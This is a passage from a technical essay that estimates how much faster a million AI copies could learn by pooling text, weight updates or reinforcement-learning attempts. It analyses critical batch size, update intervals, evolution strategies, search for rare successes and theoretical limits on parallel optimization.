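The limit is then the number of steps in a day. At two seconds a step, a day has 43,200 steps, just enough for 43,000 batches, but real steps usually take longer. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a training stage of 75,776 steps and about 600 billion tokens, which took about 8 days on 256 of NVIDIA's A100 chips. That is 9 seconds and about 8 million tokens a step. The 3.7-billion-weight model that Essential AI trained with Muon took 18 seconds a step.

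An operator whose training steps are slow can put more text into each step, but some of that text is wasted. Under the trade-off law, the model learns 1/(1 + B/B_crit) times as much from each token in a batch of B tokens as from a token in a very small batch. Multiplying this fraction by a million gives the number of copies that would produce the same learning if none of their experience were wasted.

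| Time per step | Steps in a day | Tokens per step | Equivalent number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 43,200 | 17 million | 500,000 |
| 9 seconds | 9,500 | 76 million | 180,000 |
| 18 seconds | 4,800 | 150 million | 100,000 |

Even at 18 seconds a step, the collective learns from its reading about 100,000 times as fast as one copy would. The waste would be smaller if the critical batch size were larger than OLMo's, and one recent training run suggests that it can be. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) raised the batch size of a model with 400 billion weights to 134 million tokens partway through training, eight times the OLMo value. At that batch size, a day of the collective's text would take about 5,400 steps of 16 seconds each, close to what developers already manage. They credit the Muon optimiser with a larger critical batch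 size, but they report no measurement of it. The model is also a mixture of experts, so each expert sees only a small share of the batch.

Training on all this text takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Training has to run the model on the text and also compute the gradient, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. But chips are inefficient at generating text one token at a time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, estimates that chips use about 17% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text with a 70-billion-weight model, and expects them to use 50% or more when reading a prompt, because they can process all its tokens at once. Training also processes many tokens at once, though the run in *EngGPT2* reached only 22.6%. By these figures, training on a token takes between one and about 2.3 times as much chip time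 as generating it. A company with a fixed number of chips could then run only about 30% to 50% as many copies if it also trained on everything they produced.

Even if the copies learned all they could from a day's text, they would gain less than Steinhardt's figure of 2,500 years of learning a day suggests. The collective would need 24 days to produce the 17 trillion tokens that Trinity Large trained on, so one day adds about 4% to what such a model has already read. If the loss fell by 0.06 per doubling of text, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' much smaller models, 4% more text would lower it by only about 0.004. A day of text on subjects the model had seen little of could teach it far more, so the newness of the experience may matter more than the amount.

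When new experience is scarce, the operator can train on it repeatedly, but this takes many steps. The largest model that Min trained on a fixed pool of a billion tokens did best with 20 passes in batches of 262,000 tokens, or about 76,000 steps. A million copies produce a billion tokens in two minutes, but at two seconds a step, training on them this way would take 42 hours. Batches four times larger with 12 passes need only about 11,000 steps, but in Min's runs they raised the loss from 2.977 to 3.037. This much repetition makes sense for a small collection of rare and valuable experience, such as records of a new disease, but not for most of what the copies read.

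### One averaged update at a time

In Hinton's version of pooling, the copies share weight changes instead of text. An operator may have to work this way if users won't let their documents leave their machines. All the changes start from the same weights, so the operator can take only one full step per interval, however much experience the copies gather.

Suppose each copy gathers b tokens in an interval. By the formula S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B), one copy alone needs 1 + B_crit/b updates to match one update with no noise. N copies together need 1 + B_crit/(Nb). The speedup from pooling is the ratio of the two:

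speedup = (1 + B_crit/b) / (1 + B_crit/(Nb))

For a million copies and a critical batch size of 16.8 million tokens, this gives:

| Time between updates | Tokens per copy | Copies needed for one critical batch | Speedup from a million copies | One day of pooled learning equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 17 | 1 million | 500,000 | 1,400 years of one copy |
| 1 minute | 500 | 34,000 | 32,000 | 89 years |
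| 1 hour | 30,000 | 560 | 560 | 18 months |
| 1 day | 720,000 | 23 | 24 | 24 days |

The single copy learns at almost the same rate whatever the interval, because even a full day of its experience is a small fraction of the critical batch size. The collective learns much more slowly as the interval lengthens, because it takes fewer steps and each step can improve the model by only a limited amount.

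With hourly updates, for example, 560 copies together gather 16.8 million tokens, and a step along their average gradient makes half the progress of a step along a perfect one. With 5,600 copies, the step makes 91% of that maximum progress. The other 994,000 copies can add at most the remaining 9%, because their experience, though it may be just as good, mostly confirms the direction that the first few thousand copies had already found.

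The more often copies update, the faster the connections they need. If each copy exchanges a trillion bits every two seconds, it needs a connection of 500 gigabits per second. Erdil gives the network speed of each chip in a cluster of NVIDIA H100 servers as 50 gigabytes, or 400 gigabits, per second, so the exchange would need more than one chip's full connection. With hourly updates, the same exchange needs 280 megabits per second, which a good home internet connection can carry. Copies inside one data centre could therefore update every few seconds, while copies on users' own machines could update only every hour or so. At that interval, 560 copies do about half as well as a million.

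Cursor reports a five-hour cycle for its Composer model, which would give a speedup of about 110 if the company took one step per cycle. Cursor doesn't say how many steps it takes, but it could take many because it holds its users' interactions centrally. Copies that take private steps between merges can also fit more than one step into an interval. On a bowl-shaped loss, the table's limit would then apply to the private steps, not the merges.

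### Attempts that go stale

Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts falls between these two situations. The operator can collect the attempts centrally, but they become outdated after a few updates, so the copies have to keep making new ones.

For short mathematics problems, the step counts in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* suggested a critical batch size of about 33,000 attempts and a minimum of 3 updates. If every copy makes one attempt per update, the updates needed to reach the same score are:

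| Copies | Updates | Time at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | 6 years |
| 8,192 | 15 | 8 hours |
| 33,000 | 6 | 3.2 hours |
| 1 million | 3.1 | 1.7 hours |

The times assume that each attempt uses all 16,000 tokens that the experiment allowed for a solution, which takes 32 minutes at 500 tokens a minute. In the experiment, updates with 8,192 attempts took about that long, at 34 minutes each, and updates with 32,768 attempts took 2 hours and 20 minutes each on the same machines.

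Going from 33,000 copies to a million saves only half the updates and uses thirty times as much experience per update. Copies beyond the critical batch size can never save more than half, so the saving would be about the same if the critical batch size were 10,000 attempts, close to the point where larger batches began to waste experience. Together, a million copies learn about 32,000 times as fast as one copy.

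Longer tasks may have higher limits. Suppose the copies work on projects 512 times as long as these problems, which would take 11 days at human speed. Wei and colleagues' bound allows growth in proportion to a task's length, but in their simulated robots the last eightfold increase in length raised the noise scale only 1.2-fold for the pendulum and 2.1-fold for the runner. Applying each of these growth rates three times over covers a 512-fold increase in length:

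| Growth of the limit with task length | Critical batch size (attempts) | Equivalent number of copies | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,000 | 32,000 | 35 days |
| As for the pendulum | 56,000 | 53,000 | 36 days |
| As for the runner | 290,000 | 230,000 | 44 days |
| In proportion to length | 17 million | 940,000 | 20 months |

The share of copies that are useful ranges from about 3% to nearly 100%, and the robot measurements aren't enough to determine which row is right. The last column assumes that the minimum stays at 3 updates, which may also be wrong.

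A higher limit lets more copies contribute but doesn't make the collective learn faster. In the last row, almost every copy contributes because each attempt gives so little information about how to improve, and the collective takes the longest to reach the goal. In every row, model versions are at least 11 days apart because an attempt takes 11 days. Copies could shorten that gap by sending in partial results, as the Dota agents did, if a critic can reliably judge unfinished work.

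### When parallel learning costs little

Steinhardt claimed that extreme parallelism reduces learning efficiency only slightly, partly because batch sizes in the millions are routine. Batches were already that large in 2020, when GPT-3 was trained with a batch size that *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts at about 3.2 million tokens. But a million copies would together read that much in 0.4 seconds, so the claim depends on how much time passes between updates.

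With OLMo's critical batch size, the copies must update their shared model about every 0.2 seconds to waste less than a tenth of their experience. Updating every two seconds wastes half of it, and updating hourly wastes more than 99.9%. A company that gets the experience free from its users may not care about the waste, but it would care that hourly updates give the model only 18 months of one copy's learning in a day, instead of Steinhardt's 2,500 years.

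The critical batch size is itself uncertain. A value ten times smaller, 1.7 million tokens, is close to what Zhang and colleagues measured for a model with 151 million weights. Trinity Large trained with batches not far below a value ten times larger. The speedup from a million copies, with one update per interval, would be:

| Time between updates | Critical batch size of 1.7 million tokens | 17 million | 170 million |
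|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 91,000 | 500,000 | 910,000 |
| 1 minute | 3,300 | 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 hour | 57 | 560 | 5,600 |
| 1 day | 3 | 24 | 230 |

The time between updates matters most. Lengthening it from two seconds to a day reduces the speedup by a factor of several thousand or more in every column, while a hundredfold change in the critical batch size changes the speedup by a factor of 10 to 100. For intervals of an hour or more, the speedup is almost exactly proportional to the critical batch size divided by the interval, so halving the interval increases the speedup about as much as doubling the critical batch size.

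The number of copies takes up most of Steinhardt's calculation, but it often matters least. With hourly updates, cutting the collective from a million copies to 100,000 lowers the speedup from 560 to 557. With updates every two seconds, the same cut lowers it from 500,000 to 91,000. Steinhardt's claim is therefore closest to right for a collective that reads stored text in a data centre, updates its weights every few seconds, and has a critical batch size of 100 million tokens or more. It is far off for copies that merge their weight changes once an hour, and probably also for copies that practise short problems.

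All the figures also depend on the stage of training. OLMo's critical batch size was close to zero when training began. A collective learning an unfamiliar subject may at first need only a small fraction of its copies, and the rest only once the remaining mistakes are rare and varied. Nobody has measured whether the critical batch size also starts low when a trained model learns a new subject.

### Fewer copies at higher speed

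If most copies add nothing, the operator can run fewer copies, each faster. Steinhardt worked out this tradeoff in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, a 2022 post about how quickly a model can produce one token. A chip multiplies a block of the model's weights by the data for a group of requests, and the amount of arithmetic is proportional to the block's height, its width and the number of requests. Shrinking all three by a factor of *k* leaves each chip with 1/*k*³ as much arithmetic. But chips have to wait for data when the blocks are small, so they run at only 1/*k* of their usual rate, and the multiplication finishes *k*² times faster.

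Total output falls by a factor of *k* and each remaining copy produces *k*² times as much, so the number of copies falls by a factor of *k*³. At *k* = 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 slower ones.

This exchange suits copies that make fresh attempts, because each update has to wait for the attempts to finish. If every copy makes one attempt per update, the rate of learning is proportional to

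*k*² / (1 + B_crit × *k*³/N)

which is highest when N/*k*³, the number of remaining copies, equals half the critical batch size. For a limit of 33,000 attempts, a million copies would become 16,500 copies running 15 times faster. The collective would learn about 5 times as fast as before, and its advantage over a single copy at human speed would rise from 32,000-fold to about 170,000-fold.

On real hardware, output falls much faster at high speeds than Steinhardt's rule predicts. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports a configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. The rule predicts a threefold fall in output for a tenfold gain in speed, but output fell about thirtyfold. Since each copy also ran about ten times as fast, the number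 of copies fell about 300-fold. A million copies would become about 3,300, far below the critical batch size, and together they would learn no faster than before. If the number of copies fell as a steady power of the speed between those two points, the best choice would be about 48,000 copies at 3.5 times the speed, which would roughly double the rate of learning.

Steinhardt suggested that a model could run at 125 times human speed, or about 1,040 tokens per second. He noted that memory and network delays would eventually prevent further speedups, but left them out of his calculation. Erdil explains that chips sharing a layer of the model have to combine their partial results several times per layer, and each exchange takes longer when more chips take part. Beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower, regardless of cost. For five large models on H100 chips, Erdil calculated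 top speeds of 106 to 215 tokens per second, or 13 to 26 times Steinhardt's estimate of human speed.

Newer software has moved this limit. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, which compiles a whole model into one program that stays on the chips instead of launching thousands of small ones. On a single eight-chip server, it ran a model with 744 billion weights at up to 494 tokens per second for one user, 59 times human speed. With longer prompts, it ran 2.2 times as fast as a conventional system but produced 1.5 times less output per chip. This tradeoff matches Steinhardt's rule almost exactly, although the two systems used different chips and number formats. Each server that generates text handles only one request at a time, so running even 16,500 copies this way would take 16,500 of these servers.

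Faster copies don't help with stored text, because the training steps limit how fast a model can learn from it. A training step processes all the tokens of a document at once, so its speed doesn't depend on how fast a copy can write. Steinhardt's post also explains why the exchange doesn't carry over directly to training. While a model is in use, its weights stay fixed, so each chip loads its block once. During training, the weights change at every step, and the chips have to communicate the changes. Large batches spread this communication over many examples, but cutting the work into smaller pieces makes communication a larger share of each step.

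Even so, an operator with spare chips should use them to shorten the step before enlarging the batch beyond the critical size. At the speed reported in *EngGPT2*, 256 chips would take about 19 seconds to process a batch of 16.8 million tokens. If communication took no extra time, 2,500 such chips could split the same batch and finish a step in 2 seconds. The collective would then learn as fast as 500,000 copies with no waste. If the same chips instead processed batches of 160 million tokens every 19 seconds, the figure would be only about 95,000. Communication would reduce this fivefold advantage by an amount that depends on the size of the model and the speed of the network.

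## Learning that does not depend on averaging gradients

The critical batch size limits learning only when many copies average their gradients into one model. Copies could also search for rare successes, or split into groups that learn different skills. Mathematicians have also studied how many rounds of feedback a learner needs whatever method it uses, and their answers range from a few to as many as a learner working alone would need.

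### Searching for rare successes

Suppose a problem is so hard that each attempt succeeds with probability p = one in a million, and that a program can check any answer. The collective needs only one success. If N copies each make one attempt per round, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the expected wait is

rounds = 1 / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

This is about 1/(pN) while pN is small. With attempts of 32 minutes, as in the earlier calculation for mathematics problems, the wait is:

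| Copies | Expected rounds | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 61 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 22 days |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 5.6 hours |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 51 minutes |
| 10 million | 1.0 | 32 minutes |

If one attempt in a million succeeds, a million copies working independently find the answer about 630,000 times as fast as one copy. The speedup levels off at around 1/p copies, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so fewer copies are useful on easier problems. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 copies almost always find an answer in the first round, and the other 990,000 add almost nothing.

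The formula assumes that the copies' attempts are independent and that p is above zero. If the model lacks an idea that the problem requires, every copy fails. Varying the copies partly helps. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group of different models is at least as likely to find a correct answer as the same number of identical models with the same average success rate. A hundred identical copies that each succeed 1% of the time will together find an answer 63% of the time. If one copy always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the average is the same but the group always finds the answer.

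If the goal is a proof, the first success completes the task, and the operator can send the proof to every copy. A skill that works on new problems requires further learning, because one successful example doesn't show which of its actions mattered.

Rare successes also make the gradient noisier. Let the reward be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, let s be the direction that makes one attempt's actions more likely, and let m be the average of s over successful attempts. The true gradient is then p × m, and

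noise scale = (average of |s|² over successes) / (p|m|²) − 1

The average of |s|² is never smaller than |m|², so the noise scale is at least 1/p − 1. So if the model solves a task once in a million attempts, the noise scale is at least about a million attempts, and a million copies could be useful for averaging too. Both limits fall as the model improves. If training on the first success raised the success rate to one in a thousand, the next million attempts would produce about a thousand successes. After that, the collective would need further updates to refine the skill, and the extra copies would help much less.

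### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are an early case of near-linear speedup from many learners. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, had each worker add random noise to the policy's weights, play a complete game and report the score. The update moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × average of (score × noise) / σ

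Here σ is the size of the noise. The workers know one another's random seeds and can reconstruct everyone's noise, so each needs to send only its score, a single number. On one 18-core machine, a simulated humanoid took about 11 hours to learn to walk. On 1,440 cores it took 10 minutes, so 80 times the hardware made learning about 66 times faster. On most Atari games, the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to match its final performance.

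If copies on users' machines sent each other only single numbers, communication would no longer limit them to about one update an hour. But every worker has to rebuild the random noise that all the others used, and Salimans and colleagues suggest that with many more workers or very large networks, each worker should change only some of the weights.

This method still averages gradients, however. The formula estimates the gradient of a slightly blurred version of the score, and Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that, with small enough noise, this gradient approaches the ordinary one in large models. The estimate is much noisier, though, because each score measures the effect of only one random direction, and there are as many independent directions as weights. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives a variance factor of mn + 1 for a matrix of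 m × n weights, so the noise scale is roughly the number of weights. For a model with a billion weights, a million copies would make only 0.1% of the maximum progress per step, so learning would speed up almost in proportion to the number of copies.

Experiments show that this estimate is far too pessimistic for pretrained language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 noisy versions of the model per update. Training on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given result, raised a model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%.

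Thirty noisy versions of a model can be enough because changing the weights in most directions hardly matters, so noise in those directions does little harm. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which every input appears twice, which doubles the number of weights but makes the model no harder to train. Ba and colleagues found that only a small share of the weight changes produced the gains, and that larger models need fewer noisy versions.

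Pass-or-fail scores also set a minimum number of noise samples, because two scores can tie. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) adds each piece of noise to the weights once and subtracts it once, then compares the two scores. If the scores tie, which happens with probability q, that pair adds nothing to the update. All N pairs tie with probability q^N, which is the search formula with 1 − q as the chance of success. In the paper's tests on school mathematics, five pairs or fewer were enough for a 95% chance of at least one useful comparison.

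*Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested between 100 and 5,000 noisy versions in a related method, and the gains flattened well before 5,000. With so few useful versions, most of a million copies would be idle. The largest populations have helped a model that started untrained. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way on 16 passages per step, with up to 1,048,576 noisy versions. The model predicted text better than a similar-sized Transformer trained with ordinary gradients, at 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58. The comparison is loose, because its training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours and the two networks had different designs.

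Evolution strategies may also suit a collective that searches for solutions. Ba and colleagues compared them with GRPO using equal compute. GRPO raised the chance that a single attempt succeeds more than evolution strategies did, but it often lowered the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 attempts succeeds. In 15 of 18 comparisons after training on easier problems, GRPO left both of these chances below those of the untrained model. Training of this kind can therefore make each copy better on average but make a large group of copies worse at finding rare solutions.

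### One round of guessing

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tested RandOpt, a method that does not average gradients at all. RandOpt makes thousands of versions of a trained model, each with a different random change to its weights, then tests them all, keeps the best 50 and has those vote on each answer. It needs one round, while PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies needed hundreds of updates. With the same training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat them on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. On 200 chips, a run with 2,000 versions took 3.2 minutes and brought a model with 7 billion weights to 70% on Countdown.

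This is the best evidence for the objection, but the method has limits. Part of the gain came from voting, and the other methods reached about 79% on Countdown when they also voted over 50 answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points by fixing the format of answers and 12.3 by solving problems that the original model got wrong. On an untrained network it achieved almost nothing. The gains also levelled off as the number of guesses grew, and Gan and Isola suggest that further gains may require searching farther from the trained weights, where good solutions may be rare again.

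### Dividing the work

A collective can also split into groups that learn different skills, each with its own critical batch size. If the earlier estimate for mathematics problems, a critical batch size of 33,000 attempts and a minimum of 3 updates, held for each of 30 separate skills, a million copies learning the skills one after another would need about 93 updates. Thirty groups of 33,000 copies, each learning one skill, would need 6 updates each and finish about 15 times sooner.

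Putting all 30 skills into one model is harder. Gan and Isola found that the random changes that most improved one kind of task tended to hurt others, and that this conflict grew with model size, so adding the groups' changes together may undo some of the learning. An operator can instead use distillation, which trains one model on the specialists' answers. Gan and Isola did this with their 50 best versions for school mathematics. The single model scored 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote and 58.8% for the original. Distillation used about 2% as much computation as the search, but it took ten gradient steps one after another. The 50 versions had all been chosen for the same task, so the result doesn't show how well 30 different skills would fit into one model.

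Groups can also try different ways of learning the same skill, as SAPG's groups of simulated robots did. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a population of language models with different settings and replacing some members along the way. A population of 16 explored about 1.8 times as many settings as a population of 8 and reached higher accuracy on puzzles.

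### When a few rounds are enough

Some learning needs very few rounds. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies how to choose between two treatments with uncertain results when patients are treated in groups, as in clinical trials, and the results from one group can influence only later groups. It measures success by regret, the total benefit lost compared with always giving the better treatment.

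With T patients, a doctor who learns from each patient before treating the next can keep the regret to about √T. With M groups, it is about

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For a million patients, this gives:

| Groups | Regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 1,250 |
| 1 million | 1,000 |

The doctor needs only a few groups if they grow quickly. With four groups, the doctor checks the results after about 1,600, 63,000 and 400,000 patients. After t patients, the doctor can detect any difference between treatments much larger than 1/√t. If the results are still unclear after 1,600 patients, the treatments differ by about 1/40 or less, so continuing to 63,000 patients loses at most about 1,600 units of benefit. The same calculation gives about 1,600 for each later group. For T patients, the number of groups needed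 to keep the total loss close to √T grows with log log T, so squaring the number of patients adds only about one group.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options. They proved that about log log T rounds are also necessary, even if the learner chooses the size of each group as it goes. When one option is clearly better, a fully sequential learner does much better than √T, and matching it takes about log T rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a simple method that matches it to within a constant factor in that many rounds. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) gives a method that takes about log log T rounds when each option's average payoff depends linearly on a list of features.

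A million copies could use this method to choose among ten ways of explaining fractions in about five rounds. The guarantee requires a fixed list of options whose average payoffs don't change, and enough trials to test them. With K options and T trials, the regret is about √(KT). If there are as many options as trials, this equals T, which is no better than learning nothing. There are astronomically many possible solutions thousands of tokens long, so a copy learning to write such solutions can't treat them as a list of options.

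### When parallel questions don't help

Other problems need many rounds no matter how many copies work on them. In 1994 Arkadi Nemirovski studied a learner looking for the lowest point of a convex function. In each round, the learner can get the function's height and slope at a huge number of points, but it must choose them all before seeing any results. Nemirovski constructed functions for which checking more points per round hardly helps.

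Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, explain the idea with a function built from hidden directions v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, all at right angles to one another:

f(x) = the largest of the terms (vᵢ · x − iγ)

The slope at any point is the hidden direction whose term is largest there. The small handicap iγ grows with i, so a learner can normally discover only the next unknown direction on the list. It could skip ahead only if a guess happened to point along a later direction. In a million dimensions, a random guess has an overlap of about 0.001 with a hidden direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of a million guesses reaches only about 0.005, and the best of a trillion about 0.007. Each round therefore reveals one direction, and the learner needs nearly all of them to get close to the lowest point.

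Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, rediscovered a similar construction. They proved that even if a learner asks as many questions per round as any fixed power of the number of dimensions d, its error after r rounds is still about 1/√r, the same as with one question per round. Their proof covers up to about d^(1/3) rounds, and Bubeck and colleagues extended it to about √d, apart from logarithmic factors. Beyond that point, parallel questions do help. For a model with a trillion weights, √d is a million rounds, though the logarithmic factors lower this considerably. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018), in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*, proved similar limits for other ways of measuring distance.

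Similar limits hold for losses that aren't convex, such as those of neural networks. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point*, considered smooth functions of any shape and a learner that only has to find a point where the slope is nearly zero. In high dimensions, halving the allowed slope can require four times as many rounds, however many questions the learner asks in each. Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, found the same kind of limit for a class of functions with kinks.

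These results depend on the number of dimensions. Liu shows that with a single weight, parallel questions do reduce the number of rounds, because the learner can test many values across a range at once and then search only a small part of it. With a trillion weights, even two values per weight would give far more combinations than anyone could test.

These theorems cover every algorithm that learns only from heights and slopes, so they apply more broadly than the critical batch size. But they concern the worst function a mathematician can design. Developers and copies also have more information than heights and slopes, because developers know how a network is built and copies can read and reason about what happened in an attempt. Gan and Isola's results suggest that a large pretrained model is not the worst case, since many random changes to its weights improve it and progress does not depend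 on finding a single hidden direction. An untrained network looks much more like Nemirovski's functions, because random guessing makes almost no progress.

Making a well-trained model slightly better at mathematics required an estimated minimum of 3 updates, while pretraining a model with 1.2 billion weights required a minimum of about 3,900. A model may therefore need only a few updates to learn a skill close to what it can already do, but thousands to learn a truly new one, even with a million copies at work.
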